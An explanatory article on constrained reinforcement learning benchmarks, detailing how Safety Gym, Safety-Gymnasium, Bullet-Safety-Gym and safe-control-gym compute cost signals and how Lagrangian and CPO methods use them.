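# Hand-written scalar cost signals in constrained reinforcement learning benchmarks

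## Constrained reinforcement learning and its separate cost signal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe behaviour, and limits how much cost the program may accumulate. Researchers develop these methods mostly in simulation, on shared sets of tasks called benchmarks. In these benchmarks, a programmer has written the rule that produces the cost in a few lines of code, and much of what the program learns about avoiding danger comes from that rule.

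*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of 18 constrained environments in which simulated robots cross cluttered floors. In one task, a small robot with two driven wheels and a free-rolling one at the back has to reach a green circle on a flat floor. Other circles mark hazards, which are not physical objects, so the robot can drive straight across them.

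The agent is the program that controls the robot. At each time step, it receives sensor readings about the robot's motion and nearby objects and sets the robot's two motors. The policy is the rule that turns readings into actions. Here it is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training changes the network's weights. After every action, the simulator returns a reward, which is positive when the robot moves closer to the goal and includes a bonus when it arrives. The goal then moves to a new place. After 1,000 steps, the episode ends and the simulator shuffles the layout. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. An agent that learns from return alone has no reason to steer around a hazard, because the detour takes time and crossing the hazard doesn't reduce the return.

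### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a distribution over starting states. A constrained Markov decision process, for which most papers cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book, adds one or more cost functions of the same form as the reward, each with a limit. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and C(π) for the expected total cost of an episode. With a single cost, the problem is:

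maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The cost at each step is a non-negative number, by default 1 when the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The cost threshold is d. A policy that meets this threshold is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. C(π) is an expectation, so the threshold applies to the average over episodes, and a single episode can exceed d.

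Safety Gym returns a cost at every step, separately from the reward. The benchmark's programmer decides what counts as unsafe. Ray and colleagues left the algorithm to turn step costs into a constraint and the system's human designer to choose the threshold, which sets how much unsafe behaviour is acceptable. When several kinds of unsafe behaviour carry a cost, the simulator reports each cost and a single aggregate of them all. The published Safety Gym experiments constrain only the aggregate.

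Four later suites are also relevant. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a cart that balances a pole and two simplified quadrotors, with symbolic constraints and simulated disturbances, so that control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers can compare methods on the same systems. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) combines four agents with four tasks to make 16 environments on the free PyBullet physics engine. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds Safety Gym on a maintained version of its physics engine and adds more robots, multi-agent and camera-based tasks, and a library of 16 algorithms. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moves eight such tasks onto graphics processors, where training runs up to 200 times faster than on comparable older suites.

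The formal statement varies a little between these works. Ji and colleagues discount the cost by multiplying the cost at step t by γ to the power t, with γ just below 1, so that later costs count for less. Ray and colleagues and Gronauer add up the undiscounted costs of a finite episode. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint with discounted costs and require it to hold from every starting state, but they judge policies by undiscounted episode totals averaged over 128 test episodes. A constraint can also limit the probability that the total exceeds a threshold, limit the average of the worst outcomes, or apply at every step, as in safe-control-gym. Most benchmark results nevertheless concern the expected total.

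### Why not simply lower the reward?

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the robot enters a hazard, but that penalty may be too small to prevent unsafe behavior. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training method adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

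According to Ray and colleagues, designers cannot turn a safety requirement into a penalty size by any rule they could check before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that even a fixed penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not address requirements that apply during training.

The range of penalty coefficients that work can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a smaller safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred huge costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept the cost down but never learned to earn any reward. The results from CRAX are similar across more tasks. Simply subtracting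 cost from reward produced policies within the cost limit on 88% of the easiest tasks, 38% of the mid-level tasks and 25% of the hardest, whereas a method with an adjustable penalty did so on 88%, 100% and 100%.

Safety also has what Ray and colleagues call a saturation point: once the requirement is met, reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. The threshold d represents this point directly, whereas under a penalty every remaining unit of cost still lowers the score, so the agent keeps giving up reward to remove it. This argument assumes that d is set at the saturation point, but a person chooses d and nothing in the formalism checks that choice.

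Ray and colleagues also address a more basic objection. Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can produce an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward can, so the constraint may only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. They reply that cost functions could also be learned from human feedback, and they conjecture that a separate cost would be easier to learn and reuse. A rule against striking people, for example, applies whatever a robot is building. The conjecture may well be right, but the Safety Gym experiments use only hand-written costs and do not test it.

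### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into one with an adjustable penalty. It introduces a multiplier λ, never below zero, and trains the policy to maximise

R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

while λ itself changes during training. The agent first gathers a batch of episodes with its current policy. The method averages their total costs to estimate C(π) and then updates the multiplier, in the form that Achiam and colleagues give, with α as a learning rate:

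λ ← max(0, λ + α (C(π) − d))

Suppose that d is 25, the usual limit, α is 0.01, and λ is 0.5. A batch with an average cost of 65 exceeds the limit by 40, so λ rises to 0.9, and in the next policy update each step in a hazard offsets 0.9 units of reward instead of 0.5. If the average cost then drops to 15, λ falls to 0.8. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. If the agent stays under the limit for long enough, λ falls to zero and the agent then trains on reward alone.

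This update uses only the average total cost per episode, and the same λ applies to every step. Changing λ scales the penalty for all unsafe acts equally, so only the cost function determines how much one unsafe act counts relative to another.

The multiplier λ also lags behind the agent's behaviour. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the update adds up past violations, as an integral controller does. λ keeps rising while the cost is above d, even if the cost is already falling, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit. The cost then drops too far, λ declines, and the cycle repeats. Achiam and colleagues found a related failure with their four-legged robot. It stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then the cost rose faster than the multiplier could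 follow. Starting λ at 1,000 kept simpler agents safe but could cut their return substantially.

Stooke and colleagues damped the swings by adding two terms to the update, one proportional to the current violation and one to its rate of change. How much this helps is disputed. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the modified update often fails to beat the plain one in practice. On the easiest CRAX tasks, the modified update had fewer violations during training wherever either version had any. At the middle difficulty, however, its final policies met the limit on only half the tasks, while those of the plain version met it on all of them. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) derives both updates as special cases of a broader controller.

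### CPO and the unconstrained baselines

Most constrained algorithms are based on two ordinary ones, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Each TRPO update selects the policy with the best predicted return among those whose action probabilities diverge from the current policy's by at most δ on average. PPO is meant to keep updates similarly small with a simpler, clipped objective. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add the Lagrange multiplier to these algorithms.

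In their original form, TRPO and PPO ignore cost. Benchmark papers deliberately run them this way to get a rough idea of the return available without a cost constraint, and to see whether reward and safety conflict at all. In Gronauer's 16 environments, TRPO finished with between 2.5 and 39 times the permitted cost. Avoiding hazards can reduce reward only slightly, though. In one CRAX episode that Tomilin and colleagues plot, a PPO agent cuts through the hazards and reaches 33 goals, while an agent from a constrained method goes around most of the hazards and reaches 31.

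Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, builds the limit into TRPO's update. It uses a batch of episodes to estimate how the return and the cost would each change with the network's weights, then chooses the step that raises the predicted return most while keeping the predicted cost at or below d. Since the predictions are approximate, a line search shrinks the step until estimates from the sampled data satisfy the constraint. If no permitted step can satisfy the limit, CPO uses that update only to lower the cost. CPO recomputes its multiplier at each update, so it avoids the lag of a multiplier accumulated over many updates.

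CPO comes with a guarantee. If each update solved the underlying problem exactly, the new policy's discounted cost could not exceed

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from taking one action with the new policy instead of the old. The bound is loose. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.001, values that Gronauer used, the second term is about 443 times ε. A cost of 0 or 1 per step can never total more than 100 after discounting at that rate, so the guarantee is informative only when ε is below about 0.2.

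### Cost during training

The constraint applies to the policy, but an agent that learns in the real world causes harm while it is still training. Ray and colleagues therefore report the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that training episodes averaged exactly the limit. The cost rate can be compared between runs of different lengths, although a very long run can average away a bad start. It is also the same for a wildly oscillating run and a steady one with the same total, a weakness that Ray and colleagues acknowledge.

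Others count cost differently. Gronauer disregards cost during training because a policy may learn in simulation and only need to be safe when it moves to a physical robot. Tomilin and colleagues count only the excess above the threshold, averaged over training and expressed as a fraction of d. Ray and colleagues had argued against counting only the excess, because a given amount of cost typically carries the same risk whether it falls above or below the threshold.

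Their results on all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, as rounded percentages of PPO's, were as follows.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 2% | 27% |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost. This reversed the 2017 finding, in which CPO held the cost near the limit while a Lagrangian-style method swung above and below it. Ray and colleagues attributed the reversal to approximation errors in CPO and harder environments. They had also left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO work used to make its constraint stricter. That omission cannot be the whole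 explanation, since Gronauer also left out the predictor and still brought CPO to the limit in most environments by shrinking the random variation in the agent's actions towards zero during training. Even so, TRPO-Lagrangian beat the other constrained methods in 10 of his 16 environments. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian was again the most reliable at staying within the limit, doing so on 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but it achieved the highest safe return on only two.

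## How Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium compute a cost

The algorithms above receive each cost as an already computed number. In Safety Gym, one function of just under 80 lines computes it from the positions, speeds and contacts in the simulated scene. The function is part of the engine, which builds each scene and advances it step by step. OpenAI's *engine.py* sets the engine's default values, and a later project, *CAL* by zifanwu (2024), includes a copy of the engine with the whole cost function. The seven costs in that copy match the list that ALF, a reinforcement learning library, gives for OpenAI's original.

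### One simulation step

When the agent chooses an action, the engine applies it to the robot's motors and advances the physics by ten small increments. It then computes the reward. Next, it refreshes all positions and the list of contacts, which records the bodies touching at that moment, and computes the cost. Finally, it checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

The cost therefore depends on the scene at the end of the ten increments. If the robot brushes a pillar and bounces off partway through, the contact is no longer on the list and the step's cost is zero. A violation that lasts adds a cost at every step. The engine also runs the cost function at the start of each episode and stops with an error if the result isn't zero, so no episode begins with a violation.

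Five kinds of object can produce a cost. The table gives the default rules, in metres and metres per second. The engine then converts the results to 0 or 1.

| Object | Physical form | Condition | Cost before conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Flat circle of radius 0.3, no collisions | Robot is inside the circle | 1.0 × depth |
| Vase | Light, movable block, 0.2 wide | Robot touches it | 1.0 per contact |
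| Vase | (as above) | It moves at 0.0001 or faster | 1.0 × speed |
| Vase | (as above) | It is more than 0.001 from its starting place | 0.0 × distance (off) |
| Pillar | Fixed cylinder of radius 0.2 | Robot touches it | 1.0 per contact |
| Button | Fixed sphere of radius 0.1 | Robot touches a wrong one | 1.0 per contact |
| Gremlin | Light block, 0.2 wide, moving in a circle | Robot touches it | 1.0 per contact |

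### Hazards

The hazard cost starts out as a penetration cost, which means that it begins at the hazard's edge and grows towards the centre. With h as the distance from the robot to the hazard's centre, r as the hazard's radius and k as a weight, the function in zifanwu's copy computes:

cost = k (r − h) if h ≤ r, and 0 otherwise

By default, k is 1 and the radius r is 0.3. A robot 5 centimetres inside the edge has a cost of 0.05, and a robot at the centre has a cost of 0.3. If hazards overlap, the function adds their costs. Individual tasks can change the radius, and the Goal tasks in the copy set it to 0.2.

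The distance h runs along the floor from a single point on the robot, the origin of its main body in the physics model. The robot's size doesn't enter the formula, so a wheel can hang over the edge of a hazard without incurring a cost as long as that point stays outside. For contact costs, the function compares the contact list with every part of the robot. Doggo, the four-legged robot in the suite, can therefore put a foot in a hazard without incurring a cost, but it incurs one when the same foot touches a vase.

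### Vases and pillars

Vases represent fragile objects that the robot can push around. Ray and colleagues intended the cost to cover both touching and moving them. The contact cost is 1 for each contact that the physics engine lists between the robot and a vase, so a robot touching two vases has a raw cost of at least 2.

The speed cost applies to any moving vase, even if the robot is no longer touching it, and continues until the vase has almost stopped. If a vase slides into another and sets it moving, both add to the cost. The minimum speed filters out noise, since simulated objects sink slightly into the floor and never lie perfectly still. It is 0.0001 metres per second, at which a vase takes ten seconds to move a millimetre. Rotation doesn't count, although a comment in the code suggests adding it.

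The code includes a third vase cost, for displacement, but gives it a weight of zero. With a nonzero weight, it would penalise lasting damage, whereas the default rules stop adding cost once the vase comes to rest. The function compares each vase's current position with its position at the start of the episode, so a vase that the robot moved by more than a millimetre at step 100 would produce a cost for the remaining 900 steps unless something pushed it back.

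Pillars are rigid and fixed to the floor, and they add to the cost only when the robot touches them. Because a pillar blocks the robot's way, driving into one usually also slows its progress on the task, unlike crossing a hazard.

### Wrong buttons and gremlins

In the Button tasks, the robot has to press whichever of four buttons the engine has highlighted. Pressing any other button produces a cost of 1 per contact. The same button can therefore be a goal at one moment and a hazard the next. This creates a problem when the robot succeeds, because the engine selects a new target at random while the robot is still touching the old one, which is now probably a wrong button.

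For ten steps after each success, the engine adds no cost when the robot touches a wrong button. The robot's button sensors read zero during this time, so it cannot detect where the buttons are. Gremlins and hazards remain active.

A gremlin is a block that moves around a circle of radius 0.3. The engine sets its position from simulated time, so it completes a lap about every 6.3 simulated seconds whatever the robot does. The agent has to keep out of its path, and the cost is the same whether the robot runs into the gremlin or the gremlin runs into the robot.

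The default settings in *engine.py* also include a cost of 1.0 for coming within 0.2 of a gremlin. The cost function in the copy never uses either number, so a gremlin that passes a millimetre from the robot produces no cost. ALF's list contains no corresponding cost. The programmers may have planned to penalise near misses and then dropped the idea.

### The indicator flag and the aggregate cost

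After computing the separate costs, the function adds them into an aggregate. If the setting constrain_indicator is on, as it is by default, the function then replaces every cost, including the aggregate, with 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise. This turns each into an indicator cost, which records only whether a stated unsafe condition holds. The function therefore discards the depth inside a hazard, which it computed earlier.

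Suppose the robot is 0.1 metres from the centre of a default hazard. It is also touching a vase at a single point, and the vase is sliding at 0.05 metres per second.

| Cost | Setting off | Setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 0.20 | 1 |
| Vase contact | 1.00 | 1 |
| Vase speed | 0.05 | 1 |
| Aggregate | 1.25 | 1 |

Ray and colleagues configured all their benchmark environments to use indicator costs, so their agents were trained on the costs in the right-hand column. Each step inside a hazard costs the same near the edge as at the centre, although a shorter crossing takes fewer steps. The agent's sensors report how far away the hazards are, so the policy can use that distance even though the cost doesn't depend on it.

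Switching the setting off makes the cost reflect depth within a hazard again, but it also changes the relative costs of different violations. A single default hazard can then cost at most 0.3 per step, less than a third of the cost of touching a pillar. This difference arises because one formula uses a length and the other a count, and there is no sign in the code that the programmers meant hazards to be less serious. A designer who wants graded costs would therefore need new weights, and probably a new cost threshold, since the same path through the hazards would produce a much smaller total.

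The aggregate cost has a similar problem because it can't exceed 1, so two simultaneous violations count the same as one. A robot already inside a hazard can hit a vase in the same step without raising the aggregate, and hitting five vases at once raises it no more than hitting one. A constraint on the aggregate gives the agent no reason to avoid the extra damage during those steps, though vases that keep sliding after it leaves the hazard may still incur a cost.

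Capping the cost at 1 per step can still reasonably be defended. Pushing a vase triggers both the contact cost and the speed cost, so adding the two would count one mistake twice. The cap also makes totals easy to interpret, because an episode's total cost is the number of steps with at least one violation, and the cost rate is the share of such steps in training.

Researchers who want to treat the kinds of violation differently can use the separate costs, either giving each its own threshold or adding them with weights they choose. With the indicator setting on, however, each separate cost is also reduced to 0 or 1, so the vase contact cost is 1 whether the robot is touching one vase or several.

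The aggregate also omits failures of the physics simulation. When one occurs, the engine ends the episode with a reward of −10 and records a separate cost of 1. It skips the cost function in that step, so an algorithm that reads only the aggregate never receives this cost.

### Which objects count at each level

Each Safety Gym task has three levels. Level 0 contains no unsafe objects and lets researchers check that an agent can learn the task at all. Levels 1 and 2 add obstacles. According to OpenAI's instructions, an obstacle has a cost only if the person building the scene switches on the cost for that kind of object.

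Goal level 1 and Push level 1 each contain an obstacle without a cost, a vase in Goal and a pillar in Push, where the robot has to move a box to a goal. The counts below come from Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page and its page for the Push tasks, both of which attribute the environments to Safety Gym.

| Task and level | Area for objects | Objects with a cost | Obstacles without a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
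| Goal 1 | 3 × 3 | 8 hazards | 1 vase |
| Goal 2 | 4 × 4 | 10 hazards, 10 vases | None |
| Push 1 | 3 × 3 | 2 hazards | 1 pillar |
| Push 2 | 4 × 4 | 4 hazards, 4 pillars | None |

In Goal level 1, hitting the vase does not change the cost. The vase is as solid as any other, and the agent can perceive it, since 16 of its 48 object readings are for detecting vases.

Ray and colleagues describe level 2 as very dense in unsafe elements, which is true of the Goal task only if the vases are included. Level 1 has about 0.9 hazards per square metre and level 2 has about 0.6, because the area grows faster than the number of hazards. Adding the ten vases brings level 2 to 1.25 penalised objects per square metre. Much of the added difficulty must therefore come from the vases, which the robot can set sliding, so a comparison between the two levels is not a test of how agents cope with more hazards.

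All obstacles in the Button tasks carry a cost at levels 1 and 2. Safety-Gymnasium lists four buttons, four gremlins and four hazards for level 1, all with costs. Level 2 has more hazards and gremlins.

Environments with the same name don't always follow these definitions. zifanwu's copy, which follows an earlier project's version meant to speed up training, keeps Safety Gym's environment names but changes several of the environments. Its Push level 1 has four hazards and five pillars in fixed positions, and the pillars have a cost, although a comment left over from the original, just above the new settings, still describes the pillars as unconstrained. Its Button level 2 has no gremlins. The project ran all its competing algorithms on the same modified environments, so its comparisons are fair, but its costs aren't comparable to those that Ray and colleagues published for environments with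 the same names.

### What Safety-Gymnasium kept

Safety-Gymnasium keeps Safety Gym's Goal, Push and Button tasks, their levels and the three original robots. Its documented costs also closely follow Safety Gym's code. The *Geom* page, which covers fixed objects, gives the same formula for hazards, including measuring distance to the hazard's centre. It also lists the same ten-step pause for buttons and the same contact cost for pillars. The *FreeGeom* page lists contact, displacement and speed costs for vases, with the displacement cost off by default in Goal level 2.

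Safety-Gymnasium's page on fixed objects gives the penetration formula for hazards but doesn't mention converting the result to 0 or 1. The suite probably does convert it, since it rebuilds Safety Gym's tasks. Over 100 steps at a depth of 0.1, the total cost would be 10 under the formula alone and 100 with the conversion. Anyone whose results depend on this can check by placing the robot at two depths inside a hazard and comparing the costs.

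### What it changed

The main change in Safety-Gymnasium was to the underlying software. Safety Gym depends on mujoco-py, a Python interface to the MuJoCo physics engine. The maintainers of mujoco-py stopped supporting it after 2021, and OpenAI has archived Safety Gym and doesn't expect to update it. Ji and colleagues connected Safety-Gymnasium directly to MuJoCo, which made installation easier and doubled rendering speed on CPUs.

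Safety-Gymnasium also adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots to reduce their oscillation. The cost rules are the same, but a robot that wobbles less may cross fewer hazard edges by accident, so a lower cost in Safety-Gymnasium than in Safety Gym doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithm is better at avoiding hazards.

Safety Gym returns its costs inside a dictionary of extra information, which ordinary reinforcement learning code can ignore. Safety-Gymnasium returns the cost at each step as a value separate from the reward.

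Safety-Gymnasium, the newer suite, also organises the rules differently. Its *Objects* page divides objects into fixed ones, movable ones and ones that move by themselves, and each object has a setting, off by default, that determines whether it takes part in the constraint. A programmer who designs a new task writes the reward, while Safety-Gymnasium calculates the cost automatically from the objects in the scene. This is convenient, but programmers can easily inherit a cost without considering whether it suits the task. They can replace the formula for any object.

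### What it added

Ji and colleagues added two robots for single-agent tasks, a racing car and a four-legged robot called Ant. In the multi-agent tasks, all agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and thresholds. More realistic camera-based scenes contain fixed walls, and touching a wall gives a cost of 1.

Safety-Gymnasium also adds a cost for leaving a marked area. Safety Gym's code already included a task in which the robot earns reward for driving in a circle, similar to the one in the CPO experiments, but only for debugging and without a cost for leaving the circle. Safety-Gymnasium adds boundaries that the robot can pass through, two at level 1 and four at level 2. Crossing one outwards incurs a cost of 1. The boundaries cut off parts of the circle, so the robot can't follow the entire most rewarding path without leaving the permitted area.

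The speed-limit tasks have no obstacles. They use standard MuJoCo robots, which earn more reward the faster they run. The cost depends only on their speed, so reward and safety conflict directly.

For motion in a plane, Ji and colleagues describe this cost as the Euclidean norm of the robot's two velocities:

√(vx² + vy²)

This is only the robot's speed. A speed limit also needs a maximum, presumably with a cost of 1 above it and 0 below it. If the cost were the speed itself, even slow walking would count, and the total for an episode would be proportional to the distance covered. The threshold d would then limit how far the robot could travel in an episode, and the robot could sprint at any speed if it stood still for long enough afterwards.

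## How Bullet-Safety-Gym and safe-control-gym define violations

Bullet-Safety-Gym also has a speed limit, but its cost applies only above a stated speed. The suite's four agents are a ball moved by an applied force, a four-wheeled car, a four-rotor drone and a four-legged robot called Ant. Each of the four tasks has its own cost rule. As in Safety Gym, the simulator returns the cost in a dictionary of extra information. Gronauer's package page shows an example cost of 1.0.

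### The four cost rules of Bullet-Safety-Gym

The Circle task comes from the CPO experiments. The agent earns more reward the faster it moves and the closer it stays to the edge of a circle. It incurs a cost when it leaves a safety zone defined by two boundaries.

In Gather, the agent collects green apples and avoids red bombs. It receives a reward only when it reaches an apple and a cost only when it touches a bomb.

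Reach resembles Safety Gym's Goal task. The agent incurs a cost when it collides with a solid obstacle or passes through one that has no collision shape.

In Run, the agent earns reward for running along an avenue between two boundaries. It can pass through the boundaries but incurs a cost for doing so. It also incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed threshold, which differs from agent to agent.

As Gronauer describes them, none of these rules depends on how close the agent comes to an obstacle or how far it exceeds a limit. In tasks that require the agent to detect nearby obstacles, it does so with 24 simulated laser rays.

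### Costs per step and costs per event

The task descriptions don't specify whether a violation that lasts 50 steps adds 50 or 1 to the cost. For most tasks, the costs of agents trained without a constraint show which. Gronauer reported TRPO's final costs as multiples of each task's limit, so multiplying by the limit gives the average cost per episode. The table shows this average as a percentage of the maximum number of steps.

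| Task | Ball (250 steps) | Car (500 steps) | Drone (500 steps) | Ant (1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 232 (93%) | 485 (97%) | 460 (92%) | 973 (97%) |
| Circle | 80 (32%) | 137 (27%) | 128 (26%) | 295 (30%) |
| Reach | 34 (14%) | 57 (11%) | 26 (5%) | 104 (10%) |
| Gather | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The Run totals are just below the number of steps for all four agents. Ant could hardly have begun 973 separate violations in 1,000 steps, so a continuing violation must add a cost at every step. The cost is most likely 1 for each step above the speed limit. An agent trained only to run would exceed the limit soon after the start and stay above it.

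Circle must also count a cost for each step outside the zone. If the ball incurred a cost of 1 only when it left the zone, it would have to leave about 80 times in 250 steps, or once every three steps, which is implausible for an agent travelling around a circle. The percentages are similar for all four agents, probably because about the same part of each lap lies outside the zone.

Reach is harder to interpret because its total combines both types of obstacle. If each contact counted once, the ball's cost of 34 would mean it hit a new obstacle every seven steps, so at least one type probably adds a cost at every step of contact. Crossing a pass-through obstacle would take several steps. A solid obstacle can add a cost at many consecutive steps only if the agent keeps pushing or scraping against it, since an agent that bounces off soon loses contact.

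In Gather, the average cost is at most about 1 per episode, which suggests that each bomb adds a cost of 1 only once, perhaps because it disappears on contact. A bomb that stayed in place and added a cost at every step could give the same average if agents touched bombs less often. But the task's limit of 0.2 is easier to understand if each bomb counts once, since it then allows one bomb every five episodes.

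A per-step cost measures how long a violation lasts. An agent that crosses the same pass-through obstacle twice as fast incurs about half the cost, while a bomb that counts only once adds the same cost at any speed. In Circle, speed makes little difference to the episode's total cost, because a faster agent spends less time outside the zone on each lap but completes more laps.

Per-step totals also depend on how often the simulator computes the cost. If a programmer doubles the number of control steps per second and changes nothing else, one second outside the zone adds twice as much cost, while the number of bombs touched stays the same. The cost threshold on the per-step total would then have to double to permit the same behaviour.

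It is less clear how Run combines its two costs. Gronauer calls the speeding costs "additional", which suggests that an agent speeding outside the avenue incurs a cost of 2 per step. If the simulator instead caps the sum at 1, a speeding agent can leave the avenue at no extra cost, which is the same problem that Safety Gym's aggregate cost has. No agent's average cost exceeds 1 per step, but that would also be true without a cap if the agents sped along the avenue and rarely left it.

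### Constraints as functions of state and input

In safe-control-gym, a violation occurs when a measured quantity exceeds a limit, whether or not there is an obstacle. Yuan and colleagues provide three simulated systems, each described by a state, which is a short list of numbers, and an input, which the controller sets.

| System | State | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Cart's position and velocity, pole's angle and angular velocity | Horizontal force on the cart |
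| 1D quadrotor | Height and vertical velocity | Total thrust |
| 2D quadrotor | Horizontal and vertical position and velocity, pitch angle and its rate of change | Thrust of each of two motor pairs |

The cart slides along a track and has a pole hinged to it. The 1D quadrotor can only move up and down, while the 2D one can also tilt and move sideways. Yuan and colleagues' later software also includes an example with a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions. The controller must hold a system at a fixed point or make it follow a path, such as a circle or figure of eight.

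With s for the state, u for the input and i for the control step, each constraint has the form:

c(s_i, u_i) ≤ 0 for every step i from 0 to L

Here L is the number of control steps in the episode. Unlike a cost, c can be negative. A negative value means the system is within the limit, zero means it is exactly at the limit, and a positive value means a violation.

A constraint can be linear, quadratic or a pair of bounds, and can apply to the state, the input or both. For the 2D quadrotor, a ceiling 2 metres above the ground is the linear constraint z − 2 ≤ 0, where z is the height. A quadratic constraint could keep the quadrotor within 1 metre of a point at height 1:

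x² + (z − 1)² − 1 ≤ 0

An input constraint could limit the thrust of each motor pair, whereas Safety Gym's costs depend on the resulting scene, regardless of motor effort.

Yuan and colleagues give a sample configuration with a pair of bounds for each of the cart-pole's four state variables. The cart's position must stay between −1 and 1, its velocity between −0.2 and 0.2, the pole's angle between −0.3 and 0.3, and its angular velocity between −0.05 and 0.05. The suite expresses each pair as two inequalities, so the configuration has eight constraints.

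The suite also stores each constraint as a symbolic formula and returns it at the start of an episode. A controller with a model of the system can therefore check, before acting, whether a planned series of inputs would violate a constraint. It can also differentiate the formula to find which change to the inputs would most help satisfy the constraint. A standard reinforcement learning agent does not use the formula and learns from the numbers it receives at each step.

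### What a learning agent receives

To calculate the default reward at each step, safe-control-gym adds up the weighted squared differences between the actual and desired states, then adds a similar term for the input. The reward is minus half this sum. Control engineers call the sum a cost, and the word has the same meaning in safe-control-gym's settings, but it measures task performance, not safety.

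The reward therefore does not jump at a constraint boundary. Suppose the cart's target position is 0, position has a weight of 1, and the bound is at 1 metre. Position then contributes about −0.49 to the reward at 0.99 metres and about −0.51 at 1.01 metres, though only the second position violates the constraint.

The suite reports constraint values separately, in the info dictionary returned at every step. Standard PPO doesn't read them, so it can violate a constraint throughout training without receiving any direct signal that it has done so.

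Yuan and colleagues' paper does not describe deducting from the reward or ending the episode early when the system violates a constraint. The one rule it describes for ending episodes belongs to an alternative cart-pole reward, which gives the agent 1 for every step in which the pole is upright and ends the episode when the pole tilts too far. Anyone comparing results from the suite should check each experiment's settings, since a penalty or early ending would give PPO a safety signal that the default reward lacks.

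A programmer can easily derive such signals from the constraint values. For example, a violation flag is 1 if any value is above zero and 0 otherwise. The original values can't be recovered from the flag.

### From a signed margin to a flag

For example, the cart's position, now written x, has an upper bound of 1 metre, so c = x − 1. The table shows the cart at six moments as it drifts past the bound and comes back.

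| Position x | Signed value c | Flag | Excess above the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The flag has the same value at 0.50 metres, where the cart is half a metre from the limit, and at 0.99 metres, where it is a centimetre away. It also has the same value whether the cart overshoots the limit by 1 centimetre or by 50. If the flag covers all eight constraints in the sample configuration, it doesn't show whether the cart has gone too far or the pole has tilted too much.

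The agent still receives the cart's position as part of the state, but not the location of the bound. With only the flag, it has to cross the bound at least once to detect it, and then cross or approach it repeatedly to locate it precisely. With the signed value, it could locate the bound without leaving the safe region. For example, readings of −0.8 at 0.2 metres and −0.5 at 0.5 metres lie on a straight line that reaches zero at 1 metre. The agent isn't told in advance that the relationship is linear, but even an approximate fit would show that the margin is shrinking.

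The signed value also has a useful slope, rising by 0.01 for every centimetre the cart moves towards the bound, at any position. The flag's slope is zero everywhere except at the bound, where the flag jumps.

One method in safe-control-gym, a safety layer, depends on such slopes. Before the main training, neural networks learn a linear approximation of how the constraint values change with the action. The layer then checks each action that PPO proposes and replaces any that looks unsafe with the nearest one that the approximation predicts to be safe.

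The velocity bound is 0.2 metres per second. Suppose the cart and pole together weigh 1 kilogram, the cart is moving at 0.14 metres per second, and the pole's swing is negligible. A force of 1 newton over one control step of 0.02 seconds then adds 0.02 metres per second. If PPO proposes 5 newtons, the velocity would reach 0.24 and break the constraint, so the layer would reduce the force to 3 newtons, which brings the velocity exactly to the bound. Networks trained on a flag would have no slope at 0.14, so the layer would have no basis for applying 3 newtons rather than 5.

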